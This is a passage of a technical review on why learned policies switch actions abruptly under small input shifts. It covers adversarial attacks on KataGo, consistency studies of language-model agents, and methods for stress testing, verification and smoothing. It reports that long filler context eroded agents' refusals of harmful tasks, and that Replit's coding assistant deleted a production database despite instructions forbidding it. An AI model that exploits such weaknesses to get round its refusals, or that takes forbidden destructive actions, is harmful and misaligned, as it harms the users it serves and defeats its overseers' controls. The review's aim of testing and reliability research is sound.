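The repairs worked well against the attacks the programs had trained on. After the nine rounds, for example, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers in most games with a little search. But the new attackers won with rings of slightly different size, position or contents. Tseng and colleagues note that people find these variants about equally easy to defend against, while the networks do not seem to generalize smoothly from one to the next. One attacker also got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no reason, without using a ring. This attacker won 91% of games when the network searched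 with 512 visits, but did less well when it searched more.

The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, which gives an agent little incentive to explore such positions. If so, this is another case of a strong policy producing no data about its own weaknesses. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how KataGo versions from 2025 and 2026 would do.

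These attackers searched for KataGo's weak regions, so their win rates don't measure how often it would fail in ordinary games. It probably fails very rarely. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before they did.

The Go results fit a misjudged position better than a sudden change of action. Wang and colleagues tracked KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning during the games it lost. The estimate usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. The lower estimate was correct, and KataGo's mistake was in its earlier moves, when it could still have saved the stones. This corresponds to the car in the fog example that brakes only at x = 8, when it should have braked at x = 6.

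Other evidence from Go comes closer to an abrupt switch. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and left it open in the other. The network's internal signals were similar up to its 25th layer, then diverged strongly in a few channels of the 26th. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Lan and others, in which adding two well-chosen moves made KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits. The added moves barely changed KataGo's estimate of the chance of winning at 800 visits. The action therefore changed greatly without a matching change in value, but the positions were unrealistic because their move history implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move.

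### Was an abrupt switch the cause?

An agent that fails after a distribution shift may have switched actions abruptly, but it may instead have lost skill gradually, misperceived its situation or pursued a wrong goal. To distinguish these explanations, a tester could increase the shift in small steps, record the agent's action at each step, and then intervene in a simulator.

| Explanation | Action as the shift grows | Intervention that should help |
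|---|---|---|
| Misplaced early switch, or spurious switch | Stays the same, then jumps | Keeping the earlier action past the jump |
| Late or missing switch | Stays the same for too long | Forcing the other action sooner |
| Gradual loss of skill | Drifts away from what is needed | Many small corrections |
| Wrong perception | Suits a situation that differs from the real one | Giving the agent a correct observation |
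| Wrong goal | Stays skilful but leads elsewhere | Retraining on the right goal |

Suppose the car in the fog example starts to brake at x = 4.5. A tester who raises the density in steps of 0.1 sees the action change between 4.4 and 4.5. Forcing the car to continue from there raises the return, so the switch was too early. But if a dirty lens makes fog of density 4.5 look like 6.5, braking is the right response to the image the car receives. The action jumps the same way in both cases, so the tester needs a clean image to tell them apart.

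The explanations can also combine, because a misleading input may carry the agent across a boundary. In the grid world of Weltevrede and colleagues, the background colour correlates with the best action during training, so a policy that relies on the colour may choose a wrong action when only the colour changes.

None of the experiments in this section ran the full test. Witty and colleagues came closest, since they saw a large change of behaviour after a small edit and showed that much better play was possible. But they did not test the steps in between. Their network receives greyscale images, so a tester could fade the segment in gradually and record the value of every action at each shade. A jump from moving to standing still at some shade would locate the boundary. Lan and colleagues also watched their agents, but a stranger's posture is too large a change to locate a boundary. The Overcooked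 and bus studies report only scores after the shift.

Zou et al. and de Priester et al. traced collisions to a boundary, but both teams had designed tasks in which the boundary was easy to find. The experiments show that small shifts can cause severe failures in agents at the edge of their training data. Abrupt switching is a plausible cause of these failures, but nobody has isolated it.

The same test would suit vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A tester could turn the camera by a fraction of a degree at a time, or change one word of the instruction, and record the robot's first movement, before its own motion adds further differences. The experiments above all used much smaller policies, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how these models would behave.

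## Does this happen in language-model agents?

Language-model agents also change their actions after small changes in their input. These agents use a language model to choose actions such as searching a database, sending an email or running code, and developers often train them further with reinforcement learning. Researchers have measured how much the agents' choices vary when a task is repeated, the prompt is reworded or the context is longer. It is much less clear whether the changes are more common on inputs that were rare in the training data, partly because outsiders usually can't see that data.

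### States, actions and boundaries in text

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) treats this as a reinforcement-learning problem. The state is the sequence of tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that sequence with the new token added. A tool call is a short series of tokens that names a tool, such as a calculator, and gives its inputs. The tool's output then joins the sequence, so the agent's next state depends partly on something outside the model.

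The model computes a score for every possible next token. Rewording the prompt shifts these scores and can change which token is most probable. Such a change corresponds to crossing a switching boundary, but a prompt can't approach the boundary gradually, because replacing even one word is a discrete step, with no equivalent of raising fog density from 5.99 to 6.01. People also have to judge which texts count as close.

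The scores also mean something different in a language model. If a deep Q-network gives two actions nearly equal scores, their estimated rewards are nearly equal. If a language model gives two continuations nearly equal scores, it is about equally likely to write either, but one may be much worse than the other.

### A near-tie between two tool calls

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel "my Friday booking". The agent can either look up the user's bookings or immediately cancel the first one listed for Friday. The model gives the first token of the lookup a probability of 51% and the first token of the cancellation 49%. With *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token, the agent looks up the bookings every time. If the user instead writes "Friday's booking" and the probabilities swap, the agent cancels immediately. If the user has two bookings that day, it may cancel the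 wrong one.

Many agents instead draw each token at random according to its probability. For these agents, the rewording raises the chance of an immediate cancellation only from 49% to 51%. But two runs with the same prompt start with different tool calls about half the time, and ten runs all start with the same call only about 0.2% of the time. A *temperature* setting, the inverse of λ in the softmax formula, controls this randomness. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 would raise the probability of the lookup only from 51% to 60%. Once runs have made different first calls, their contexts contain different tool outputs, and they may continue to diverge.

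Even greedy decoding can give different results for the same input. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, got identical answers from two runs of 200 questions when they processed one question at a time. With batches, repeating a test changed up to 7% of the answers in three multiple-choice sets and 49% in a set with numerical answers. A likely reason is that batching slightly changes how the hardware rounds numbers, which can reverse a near-tie between possible next tokens.

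### Repeated runs of the same task

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents based on four models ten times on each of 200 questions, at a temperature of 0.7. The agents could search for documents, retrieve one or give a final answer. The table separates questions where an agent used at most two different sequences of actions from those where it used at least four.

| Model | Average number of sequences in ten runs | Correct, at most two sequences | Correct, at least four sequences |
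|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 86% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 87% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82% | 65% |

Hard questions cause both disagreement between runs and errors, which explains part of the difference. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the correlation between varied behaviour and correct answers was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and about zero for Claude. Claude behaved consistently across runs in 61% of its errors, so agreement between runs doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Mehta attributes such errors to an early wrong action that commits the agent to a bad path, much as a car might commit to the blocked side of an obstacle.

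*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the consistency of agents' tool choices separately from that of the inputs they gave the tools. Six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times, at a temperature of 1. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequences of tools and 0.69 for the inputs. Ambiguous requests lowered both.

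Agents that chose their tools consistently completed 90% of tasks correctly, compared with 61% for the less consistent half. Differences in the tool inputs had no clear relation to success, probably because many were different phrasings of the same search. Most action changes in the Catch experiment were harmless for a similar reason. Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences appeared within the first two steps, but this early timing is less striking because even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average.

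The average score can stay almost the same while the outcomes of individual tasks change. *Unsatz* (2026) tested scientific discovery in 80 simulated worlds, giving agents based on DeepSeek and Gemini models three attempts at each world. Later attempts succeeded in 49 of the 70 comparisons where the first attempt had succeeded, and in 16 of the 250 where it had failed. The outcome therefore changed in 37 of the 320 comparisons, but the success rate fell only from 22% to 20%. Each attempt used a different seed for random noise, so the data probably differed between attempts.

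*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of variation with the formula (2p − 1)², where p is an agent's success rate on one task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The paper tests 15 models on two benchmarks with this and 11 other measures. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, and less than accuracy did.

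An agent that behaves consistently when it repeats one task may behave differently on another. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent based on Llama-405B had a consistency score of 0.348 within a task and 0.071 across all tasks. But different tasks can require different strategies, so the lower score doesn't show that the agent was wrong to switch.

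### Reworded prompts and tool descriptions

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording by dividing accuracy on reworded prompts by accuracy on the originals. This ratio can miss changes in individual decisions. If rewording makes ten tasks fail and ten others succeed, the agent still gets a perfect robustness score.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also recorded whether the agent called a tool. They tested six open models with five wordings of each question, using greedy decoding. On one question about a molecule, Qwen3-8B used an atom-counting tool under four wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. When the researchers put the tool's result directly in the prompt, the model answered correctly under all five.

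This is close to an abrupt switch, since a rewording changed the action and made the answer wrong. Whether a model called a tool also mattered in the molecule questions generally, because models that called one were right at least 97% of the time. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the wordings that led to the most and the fewest episodes with a tool call.

| How the agent called tools for molecule questions | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
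|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 43 | 27 | 22 |
| Plain text, with the first answer refused if it made no call | 1 | 14 | 21 |
| Plain text, with a different tool description | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| The model's own tool-calling format | 0 | not tested | 0 |

Using the model's own format removed the effect here, but on mathematics problems Qwen3-8B still called a tool in 24% to 84% of episodes, depending on the wording.

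The wordings did not all mean the same thing. One asked for the answer alone, which a model could take as an instruction not to use tools. Removing that clause reduced Llama-3.1-8B's range on graph questions from 69 percentage points to 9. The results are also shares of episodes, which don't show how close the model was to making the other choice in any one episode, so the missed calls may not have been near-ties.

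Changing a tool's description can have a similar effect. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that edits to the description alone could make GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use a tool up to ten times as often. This was the largest effect among the edits tested, so ordinary rewording would probably matter less.

### Longer contexts

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to the prompts of agents doing tasks with several tool calls, including harmful tasks that the agents should have refused. With random filler after the task description, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's scores dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, although its stated limit was 2 million. Its refusal rate started at about 80% and fell to about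 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section.

Grok's score was close to zero at 200,000 tokens, so the fall in its refusals doesn't mean that it completed more harmful tasks. The curves also average over many tasks, so a gradual rise in refusals could consist of abrupt switches at a different length in each task. Recording the action on one task as the filler grew would show whether it did.

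Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that long inputs may be outside the training distribution because training focuses on shorter ones. This would fit the explanation for controllers, but they didn't test the idea. They also found that putting the filler before the task description did less harm, so the distance between the instruction and the point where the model acts seems to matter as well as the total length.

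### Small changes in reward

The measurements so far were made on models that had finished training. Xu asks how much the optimal policy can change if developers slightly change the reward used in training.

If no single reward changes by more than r, no optimal action value changes by more than r/(1 − γ). The best action can still change suddenly, even though the values change gradually. Using r/(1 − γ) as the error e in the earlier 2e condition, an action gap of g guarantees that the best action stays the same only while r is below g(1 − γ)/2. With γ = 0.99 and a gap of 0.1, this limit is 0.0005.

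If two actions are exactly tied for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make a policy switch between them. Xu proves this by raising the value of one tied action by a small amount ε and working backwards to find a reward function that produces the new values. This reward function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε. The raised action is now the only best action, so a policy that had chosen the other must switch.

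Ties in reward are plausible in language-model training because many rewards depend only on the final answer. Suppose two correct solutions to a mathematics problem both earn 1, but one has 200 tokens and the other 600. If developers add a penalty of one millionth per token, only the short solution is optimal. Switching from the long solution to the short one raises the reward by just 0.0004, but it could still be harmful if the reward leaves out something important, such as whether the solution follows the user's instructions.

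The proof assumes discounted rewards, compact sets of states and actions, and rewards and transitions that vary continuously. A finite vocabulary and a maximum text length automatically satisfy all of these except discounting. The proof also makes a stronger assumption, that training finds an exactly optimal policy, which real training does not. Xu also proves that the policy changes gradually with the reward if training adds a bonus for randomness.

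The theorems are about changes to the reward during training, not drift in the input to a finished policy. Xu mentions that the theory could also explain sudden changes after small edits to a prompt, but none of the theorems cover this.

To test the theory, Xu trained a model based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B with three reward models, then trained another after slightly changing the safety reward model. The two trained models performed quite differently on several safety and values benchmarks. This fits the theory, but Xu compared only one training run of each, and ordinary randomness in training can also produce different policies.

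### Tool outputs that are rare in training

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a training problem in contexts that follow a tool's output. Many training methods weight each update by an action's probability under the current model divided by its probability under a reference model. If the probability rises from 0.5 under the reference model to 0.509 under the current one, this ratio is 1.018. The same increase from 0.001 gives a ratio of 10. A few actions with low probability under the reference model can therefore dominate the updates and make them vary much more.

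In small experiments, Microsoft tracked the 95th percentile of the ratio's absolute logarithm. It grew steadily in contexts after tool calls, but stayed stable or fell in text-only contexts. Restricting the tools' outputs suppressed the growth. Average reward and loss showed no corresponding change.

These experiments concern the stability of training and don't show that a finished agent switches actions when its input drifts. They suggest that tools can take an agent into contexts its reference model rarely produces, and that averages can hide the resulting problems. Microsoft says the experiments were short and too small for strong statistical claims.

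### How much of the controller account applies

The near-tie explanation applies well to language models, since they also choose by comparing scores, and an early choice affects everything that follows. The link with rare training data has much weaker support. Many of the changes occurred with ordinary questions in plain English, and none of the studies checked whether the changes were related to how often similar text appeared in training. A direct test would need a model with known training data, a series of gradually changed contexts, and a record of the probability of each tool call.

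The rates may also be out of date, because most of the named models are from 2025 or earlier and newer agents may be more consistent.

Publicised incidents don't show whether this happens in language-model agents. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A near-tie between actions could have caused this, but so could a misunderstood instruction, and they don't attribute the incident to either.

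## How can unstable regions be found before deployment?

Random testing finds rare failures slowly because most episodes occur in conditions the policy handles well. Developers can do much less testing if they search directly for failures and for the boundaries where the policy switches actions. Locating one boundary may take only ten queries to the policy, but proving that an action stays the same throughout a neighbourhood can be impractical for a large network.

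### Tracing a boundary

Suppose a car steers left when it is 0.5 m to the left of the centre line and right when it is 0.5 m to the right. Its action must change somewhere in the metre between, and a tester can find the place by repeated halving:

1. Ask the policy for its action at the midpoint of the interval.
2. Keep the half whose two ends have different actions.
3. Repeat until the interval is narrow enough.

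Halving a 1 m interval ten times narrows it to 1/1,024 m, or about 1 mm. If the policy outputs a steering angle instead of choosing from a fixed set of actions, the tester can keep the half where the angle changes more each time. If the policy varies gently, the change shrinks with the interval. If the output still changes by 0.8 across the last millimetre, the local Lipschitz constant is at least 800 per metre.

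The tester then has to find out whether the switch is correct. The tester can use the training logs to count how many recorded states were close to the boundary. In the fog example, the car with the steep line switches at x = 5.33, but the training data stopped at x = 4, so the count is zero. A count of zero makes the boundary suspect but does not prove it wrong.

Next, the tester starts a simulator at the boundary and forces the car to take each action in turn. At a correct boundary, both actions would have the same expected return. At x = 5.33, the expected return is 4.67 for continuing and 4 for braking, so the car brakes too early. If individual returns have a standard deviation of 2, the tester needs about 72 runs of each action for the difference of 0.67 to be twice its standard error.

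The forced action has to last long enough. If the tester makes the car continue for only one step before handing back control, the car brakes immediately, and the comparison measures only the effect of a short delay. Comparing the actions some distance from the boundary also helps. If a car brakes only at x = 8, braking is better by 2 at that point. The tester can then move back until the two returns are equal, which happens at the correct switching point, x = 6.

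Repeatedly halving an interval finds only one switch on one path. Suppose the car correctly brakes from x = 6 but wrongly continues between 9 and 10. A tester who starts with the interval from 4 to 12 queries 8, then 6, and misses the mistake. Evenly spaced queries would find it if they were less than one unit apart, but a grid with ten values for each of six variables requires a million queries.

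The midpoint between two camera images overlays one on the other, producing an image that no camera would record. A better method is to repeatedly halve the range of a simulator setting, such as fog density, and render a new image at each midpoint.

Pokou recommends concentrating queries near boundaries, because queries deep inside an action region reveal little about where the region ends. *Low-Complexity Policy Tessellations in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a small action gap to identify states close to a boundary. A tester with access to a Q-network could therefore start with the states that have the smallest estimated gaps. But Pokou's results on recovering a whole boundary from queries apply to optimal policies with regular action regions, and a trained network may have extra, isolated action regions that violate this assumption.

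A policy that never brakes has no boundary between braking and not braking, so testers can find the missing switch only if they know where it should be. For conversational agents, written rules sometimes specify this. *AdaT²* (2026) tests an agent with requests on both sides of such a rule, such as requests to raise a card's daily cash limit when the agent has not raised it in the past 24 hours and when it has.

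### Testing rare conditions more often

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) developed a way to concentrate tests on difficult conditions and still estimate how often the agent would fail in normal use. They used two simulated tasks. A car had to drive around randomly generated tracks without hitting a wall, and a humanoid that started in a range of postures had to stand without falling.

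The final humanoid agent failed only about once in 110,000 episodes, and its whole training took about 300,000. Its own failures were therefore too rare to train a predictor. Earlier versions of the agent had failed more often, so the researchers used those instead:

1. Record the starting conditions, the version of the agent and the outcome of each training episode.
2. Train a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the version.
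3. To find a failure, draw many starting conditions and run the final agent from the one with the highest prediction. Repeat until it fails.
4. To estimate the failure rate, draw conditions at random but favour those with high predictions, then correct the result for this preference.

The table compares this method with random testing. It gives medians over five agents for finding a failure, and the number of episodes needed to estimate the rate to within a factor of three of its true value 95% of the time.

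| Task | Find a failure: random | Find a failure: guided | Estimate the rate: random | Estimate the rate: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

In the median case, guided search found a failure with 198 times fewer episodes in the driving task and 3,100 times fewer in the humanoid task. Estimating the failure rate took about 14 times fewer episodes in the driving task and 34 times fewer in the humanoid task. The time savings were smaller because the predictor had to be trained, but finding a humanoid failure took 76 minutes, including training, instead of 77 hours.

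A simpler method is to replay the conditions in which the agent failed during training. For the humanoid, this was often faster than random testing, but it found no failures for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle the replayed postures while still failing from others.

### Correcting the failure rate

The correction is called *importance weighting*. If a condition x has probability p(x) in normal use and the tester chooses it with probability q(x), each test of it gets the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate from n tests is

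P̂ = (1/n) · Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if test i ends in failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose dense fog occurs on 1 in 1,000 journeys and the tester uses it in half of all episodes. Each foggy episode gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 1,000 test episodes contain 75 failures, all in fog, the estimated failure rate is 75 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.00015, which equals the fog car's true rate from the earlier example. The estimate has a relative standard error of about 11%, and random testing would need roughly 590,000 journeys to be as precise.

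Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate varies least when q(x), the probability of testing condition x, is proportional to its natural frequency p(x) times the square root of its failure probability. If two conditions occur equally often, the tester should therefore choose one that causes failure 1% of the time ten times as often as one that causes failure 0.01% of the time. In practice, the tester has only predicted failure probabilities. Errors in these predictions make the method less efficient but do not bias the estimate, as long as every condition that can cause a failure has some chance of being selected.

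An unbiased estimate can still be too low in most tests. Suppose the fog car also fails on 30% of journeys into low sun, that low sun has a natural frequency of 0.001, and that the predictor has missed this. The true failure rate is then 0.00045. The 500 episodes outside fog would include low sun only about once in every two tests, so there is an 86% chance that the tester sees no low-sun failure and again estimates 0.00015, a third of the true rate. If one occurs, its weight is almost 2, and the estimate jumps to about 0.00215, nearly five times too high. These errors average out only over many repetitions of the whole test. If the tester never includes low sun, the estimate is too low on average as well.

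The predictor can miss a failure mode if the final agent fails in ways its earlier versions did not. This could happen if one of the last training updates moved a switching boundary. Uesato and colleagues note that their predictor usually overestimates the risk because it learned from weaker agents. For the humanoid, they also designed it to predict more failures in conditions far from its training data. Running random tests alongside the guided ones adds some protection and requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

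The correction also requires knowing how often each condition occurs naturally. If dense fog is three times as common as the tester assumed, the true rate of fog failures is three times the estimate.

### Later work on stress testing

Several later tools also learn from training logs, but most predict failure directly from the starting conditions. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model of the environment and of the agent's behaviour. It uses this model to generate several episodes from each set of starting conditions, scores the conditions by how likely those episodes are to end in failure, and runs the highest-scoring ones in the real simulator.

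Researchers tested agents that park a car, balance a humanoid and drive a small car using camera images. In 50 simulator runs, the best version of their method found an average of 14.5, 21.5 and 12.2 new failures in the three tasks. The best competing predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, although the difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant. Random testing found fewer than one failure in each car task and at most four in the humanoid task.

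Xu and colleagues also identified two problems with earlier evaluations. One is that training logs go out of date. When they repeated recorded episodes with the final agents, between 2% and 10% of the outcomes changed. In the parking task, 71 failures became successes and 20 successes became failures, though chance may explain some of these changes. The other is that a search which starts from known failures can find the same ones again. In the camera-driving task, one version of DreamTest produced about 37 failures per 50 runs, 33 of them exact repeats.

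The predictions were less reliable in some unfamiliar conditions. In the parking task, the score ranked a failing case above a successful one about 82% of the time on held-out cases similar to the training data, and 81% of the time when starting positions were beyond the training range. This fell to 63% when the goal was a parking slot not used in training, compared with 50% for a random score.

DreamTest also uses a learned copy of the policy inside its imagined episodes. For the camera-driving agent, this copy explained only 64% of the variation in the real agent's actions. The copy is trained to minimize squared error, which tends to blur sharp changes between two actions, so it could misplace a switching boundary or miss a narrow unstable region. Xu and colleagues did not test whether this happens. The copy cannot create false failures, however, because the final runs use the real policy.

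DreamTest selects the highest-scoring conditions instead of sampling them with known probabilities, and its scores are useful only for ranking, so the number of failures found this way does not give a failure rate.

### Searching for bug states

Software testers have long used automated search to find inputs that make a program misbehave. To apply this to a policy, they need a budget of test runs and a *test oracle*, a rule for deciding whether the behaviour is wrong, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) explains. The search typically has four steps:

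1. Generate some starting states or episodes.
2. Run the policy and let the oracle judge the results.
3. Change the most suspicious cases slightly to produce new ones.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm for the third step. The algorithm combines and alters earlier episodes, using learned models to direct the search towards likely failures. On two standard problems, it found more faults in deep Q-learning agents than random testing did.

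*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) first uses a search program to solve the task. Wherever the program reaches a dead end and has to back up, the method creates a test that starts the agent nearby. The paper calls these places "boundary states". They are dangerous situations, but they need not lie where the policy switches actions. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) spreads its tests evenly and gives priority to the edges of the allowed input range. This may help find failures at the edge of the training distribution, but training data can also be rare in the middle of the range.

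A crash is easy to detect, but it may have been unavoidable. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing how a policy performs in each state and in an easier version of it, such as the same road with an obstacle removed. Every solution to the original state must also work in the easier one. If the policy does worse in the easier state, that state is a *bug state*, because the policy could have done better there.

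Returns vary by chance, so the oracle runs the policy several times in each state and pairs the results. It reports a bug only if the easier state has the lower return in every pair. If the policy is equally good in both states, this would happen in all ten of ten independent pairs about once in 1,000 tests.

In the fog example, thinner fog is easier. A car that does not brake until x = 8 gets 2.5 by continuing at 7.5 but 4 by braking at 8. The oracle reports this late switch because the car does worse in the easier state. It would also report the island from 9 to 10, where the car wrongly continues. But it would miss a car that brakes too early, at 4.5, because that car gets 4 there and in all thicker fog, so it never does worse in an easier state.

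Eniser and colleagues also retrained the policy on the bugs they found. They created a pool of 500 or 1,000 state pairs for each task, tested the policy on the pool after every 2% of training, and started some of the following episodes from the bug states. The algorithm was more likely to select states that had failed repeatedly. When returns were changing sharply, it used fewer bug states so that the policy could still solve ordinary episodes.

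The comparison used policies that earned similar rewards, with five training runs per method. The number of bug states fell clearly in Lunar Lander and a highway-driving task, and slightly in two grid worlds. Results were mixed for an intersection task and a two-legged walker. High-reward policies became slightly less common with retraining.

These results probably overstate the benefit, because the extra training states and the test states came from the same pool. A policy could improve on states from that pool without improving elsewhere, as happened when KataGo learned to resist known attacks but lost to new variants. A stronger test would use test states from a different pool.

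### Proving that the action stays the same

*Formal verification* uses mathematics to check every input in a set, including untested ones. The simplest version uses a Lipschitz constant, L. If the highest-scoring action leads by m, and this lead changes by at most L per unit of input, the action cannot change within a distance of m/L. In the steep-line example, "continue" leads by 1.6 at x = 4 and the lead falls by 1.2 per unit of fog, so the action stays the same for another 1.33 units, up to the switch at 5.33.

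A neural network rarely has such a simple slope, so a verifier works through the network itself. Drawing on Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, the process can be summarized as follows:

1. Choose a state and a neighbourhood around it, such as all sensor readings within 0.05.
2. State the required property, for example that "brake" has the highest score throughout the neighbourhood.
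3. Either search for an input that breaks the property, or calculate bounds on the scores for all the inputs together.
4. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, divide the neighbourhood into smaller pieces and check each one.

Loose bounds can prevent a verifier from proving a property that is true. Suppose a network calculates the lead of "brake" as u − v + 0.3, where u and v both equal the same input, which lies between 0 and 1. The lead is always 0.3, but a simple method that tracks u and v separately allows u = 0 and v = 1, which gives a lead of −0.7. If the verifier divides the input range into four equal pieces, u and v can differ by at most 0.25 within each piece, so the lower bound on the lead rises to 0.05 and the proof succeeds. With 20 inputs, dividing every range into four would produce about a trillion pieces.

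Modern verifiers use tighter bounds and choose their divisions carefully, but the problem is NP-hard, and the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The difficulty also depends on the number of inputs and the size of the neighbourhood, so there is no single maximum number of neurons. The reinforcement-learning benchmarks that Marzari and colleagues compare use fully connected ReLU networks for tasks such as balancing a pole, landing a simulated spacecraft and avoiding aircraft collisions. They report that existing methods struggle to scale to transformers, whose calculations also break the assumptions behind many verifiers.

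Some methods map all the inputs in a chosen set that lead to an unsafe action. For one aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 1 hour 46 minutes. An approximate method took 0.3 seconds, covered 90.5% of the unsafe region and had an error of 0.06%. Such a map can show developers where to collect more data, but the approximate one misses 9.5% of the unsafe region, so inputs outside it are not proven safe.

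A verifier can prove that a policy's action is constant across a neighbourhood even when the action is wrong. For example, the car with the steep line brakes at every density from 5.4 to 5.9, although continuing is better throughout. If the car instead brakes only at x = 8, its action is constant from 5.9 to 6.1, where it should change. To prove that an action is correct, a developer must specify the right action for each part of the neighbourhood, which is possible for an obstacle directly ahead but harder for a choice between two reasonable actions.

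Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass a check on each individual decision and still become unsafe as small errors accumulate. Verifying whole episodes requires a model of the environment, and the bounds become looser as episodes get longer. If the policy has memory, verification must also cover every memory state that could occur.

### Comparing access, cost and claims

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Strongest claim it supports |
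|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary tracing | Policy's actions in chosen states, training logs and a simulator | About ten queries per boundary, then tens or hundreds of simulator runs | The action changes here, and one action earns more |
| Targeted search with weighting | Logs of training outcomes, a simulator and natural frequencies | Training a predictor, then hundreds or thousands of runs | An estimated failure rate, if the tests cover all important failure modes |
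| Search-based software testing | A simulator and a test oracle | Often tens to thousands of runs | These particular failures exist |
| Formal verification | The network's weights and a precise property | Seconds to hours for small networks, often impractical for large ones | The property holds for every input in the neighbourhood |

A developer who has only the finished policy and a simulator can still trace boundaries and search for bugs, but can't tell how often the states they find came up in training. Estimating a failure rate also requires data about the conditions of use. Verification gives a stronger guarantee than the other methods, but the guarantee covers a narrower question.

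The methods also differ in how far beyond the training data they can search. Uesato and colleagues searched only conditions from the training distribution, so their search would not have tested fog of density 5 if training stopped at 4. Boundary tracing and verification need only an input for the policy, so they can find a switch at 5.33. But if the simulator cannot produce fog that dense, the developer needs another source of evidence about which action is better there.

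## What can training do to reduce the risk?

Developers can train a policy to change its actions more smoothly, or give it more experience in states where it is likely to switch actions at the wrong point. Smoothing clearly reduces jitter, and in several tests it also helped robots cope with conditions absent from their training. But it does not teach a policy which action is right in an unfamiliar state, and it makes the policy worse where the right behavior is to switch abruptly. Training on rare states addresses the cause more directly, provided developers can produce those states.

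### Penalizing changes in action

A widely copied smoothing method is CAPS, which Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, designed for policies that output numbers such as motor commands. It subtracts two penalties from the usual training objective J:

J − λ_T · ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S · ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖

Here π is the policy, s_t and s_{t+1} are successive states, and s̄_t is a random state close to s_t. The λ_T penalty discourages changes in action over time. The λ_S penalty discourages different actions in similar states, which should make the policy less sensitive to sensor noise.

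In one simple test, an agent tracked a goal on a line. It observed its distance from the goal, and the ideal action was to move by that distance. Without the penalties, agents learned to move at close to full strength in one direction or the other, so they kept overshooting. Adding the penalties brought their actions much closer to the ideal. The task had one dimension and no noise, so rare data probably did not cause the abrupt switching.

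Mysore and colleagues also introduced a smoothness score, which splits a sequence of actions into frequencies and sums the strength of each multiplied by its frequency. Rapid alternation raises the score, so a lower score means smoother actions. CAPS lowered the score on all four simulated benchmarks with all four algorithms tested. For a pendulum controlled by TD3, the score fell by 87%, but the reward also fell, from −153 to −173. For a four-legged walker, the average reward rose with every algorithm. On a real drone, CAPS cut power consumption by almost 80% compared with an earlier learned controller.

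*Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that in the CAPS experiments, the penalty over time affected smoothness more than the penalty on nearby states did. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the penalty over time and increases its weight steadily during training, so that the policy can learn the task before it learns to be smooth.

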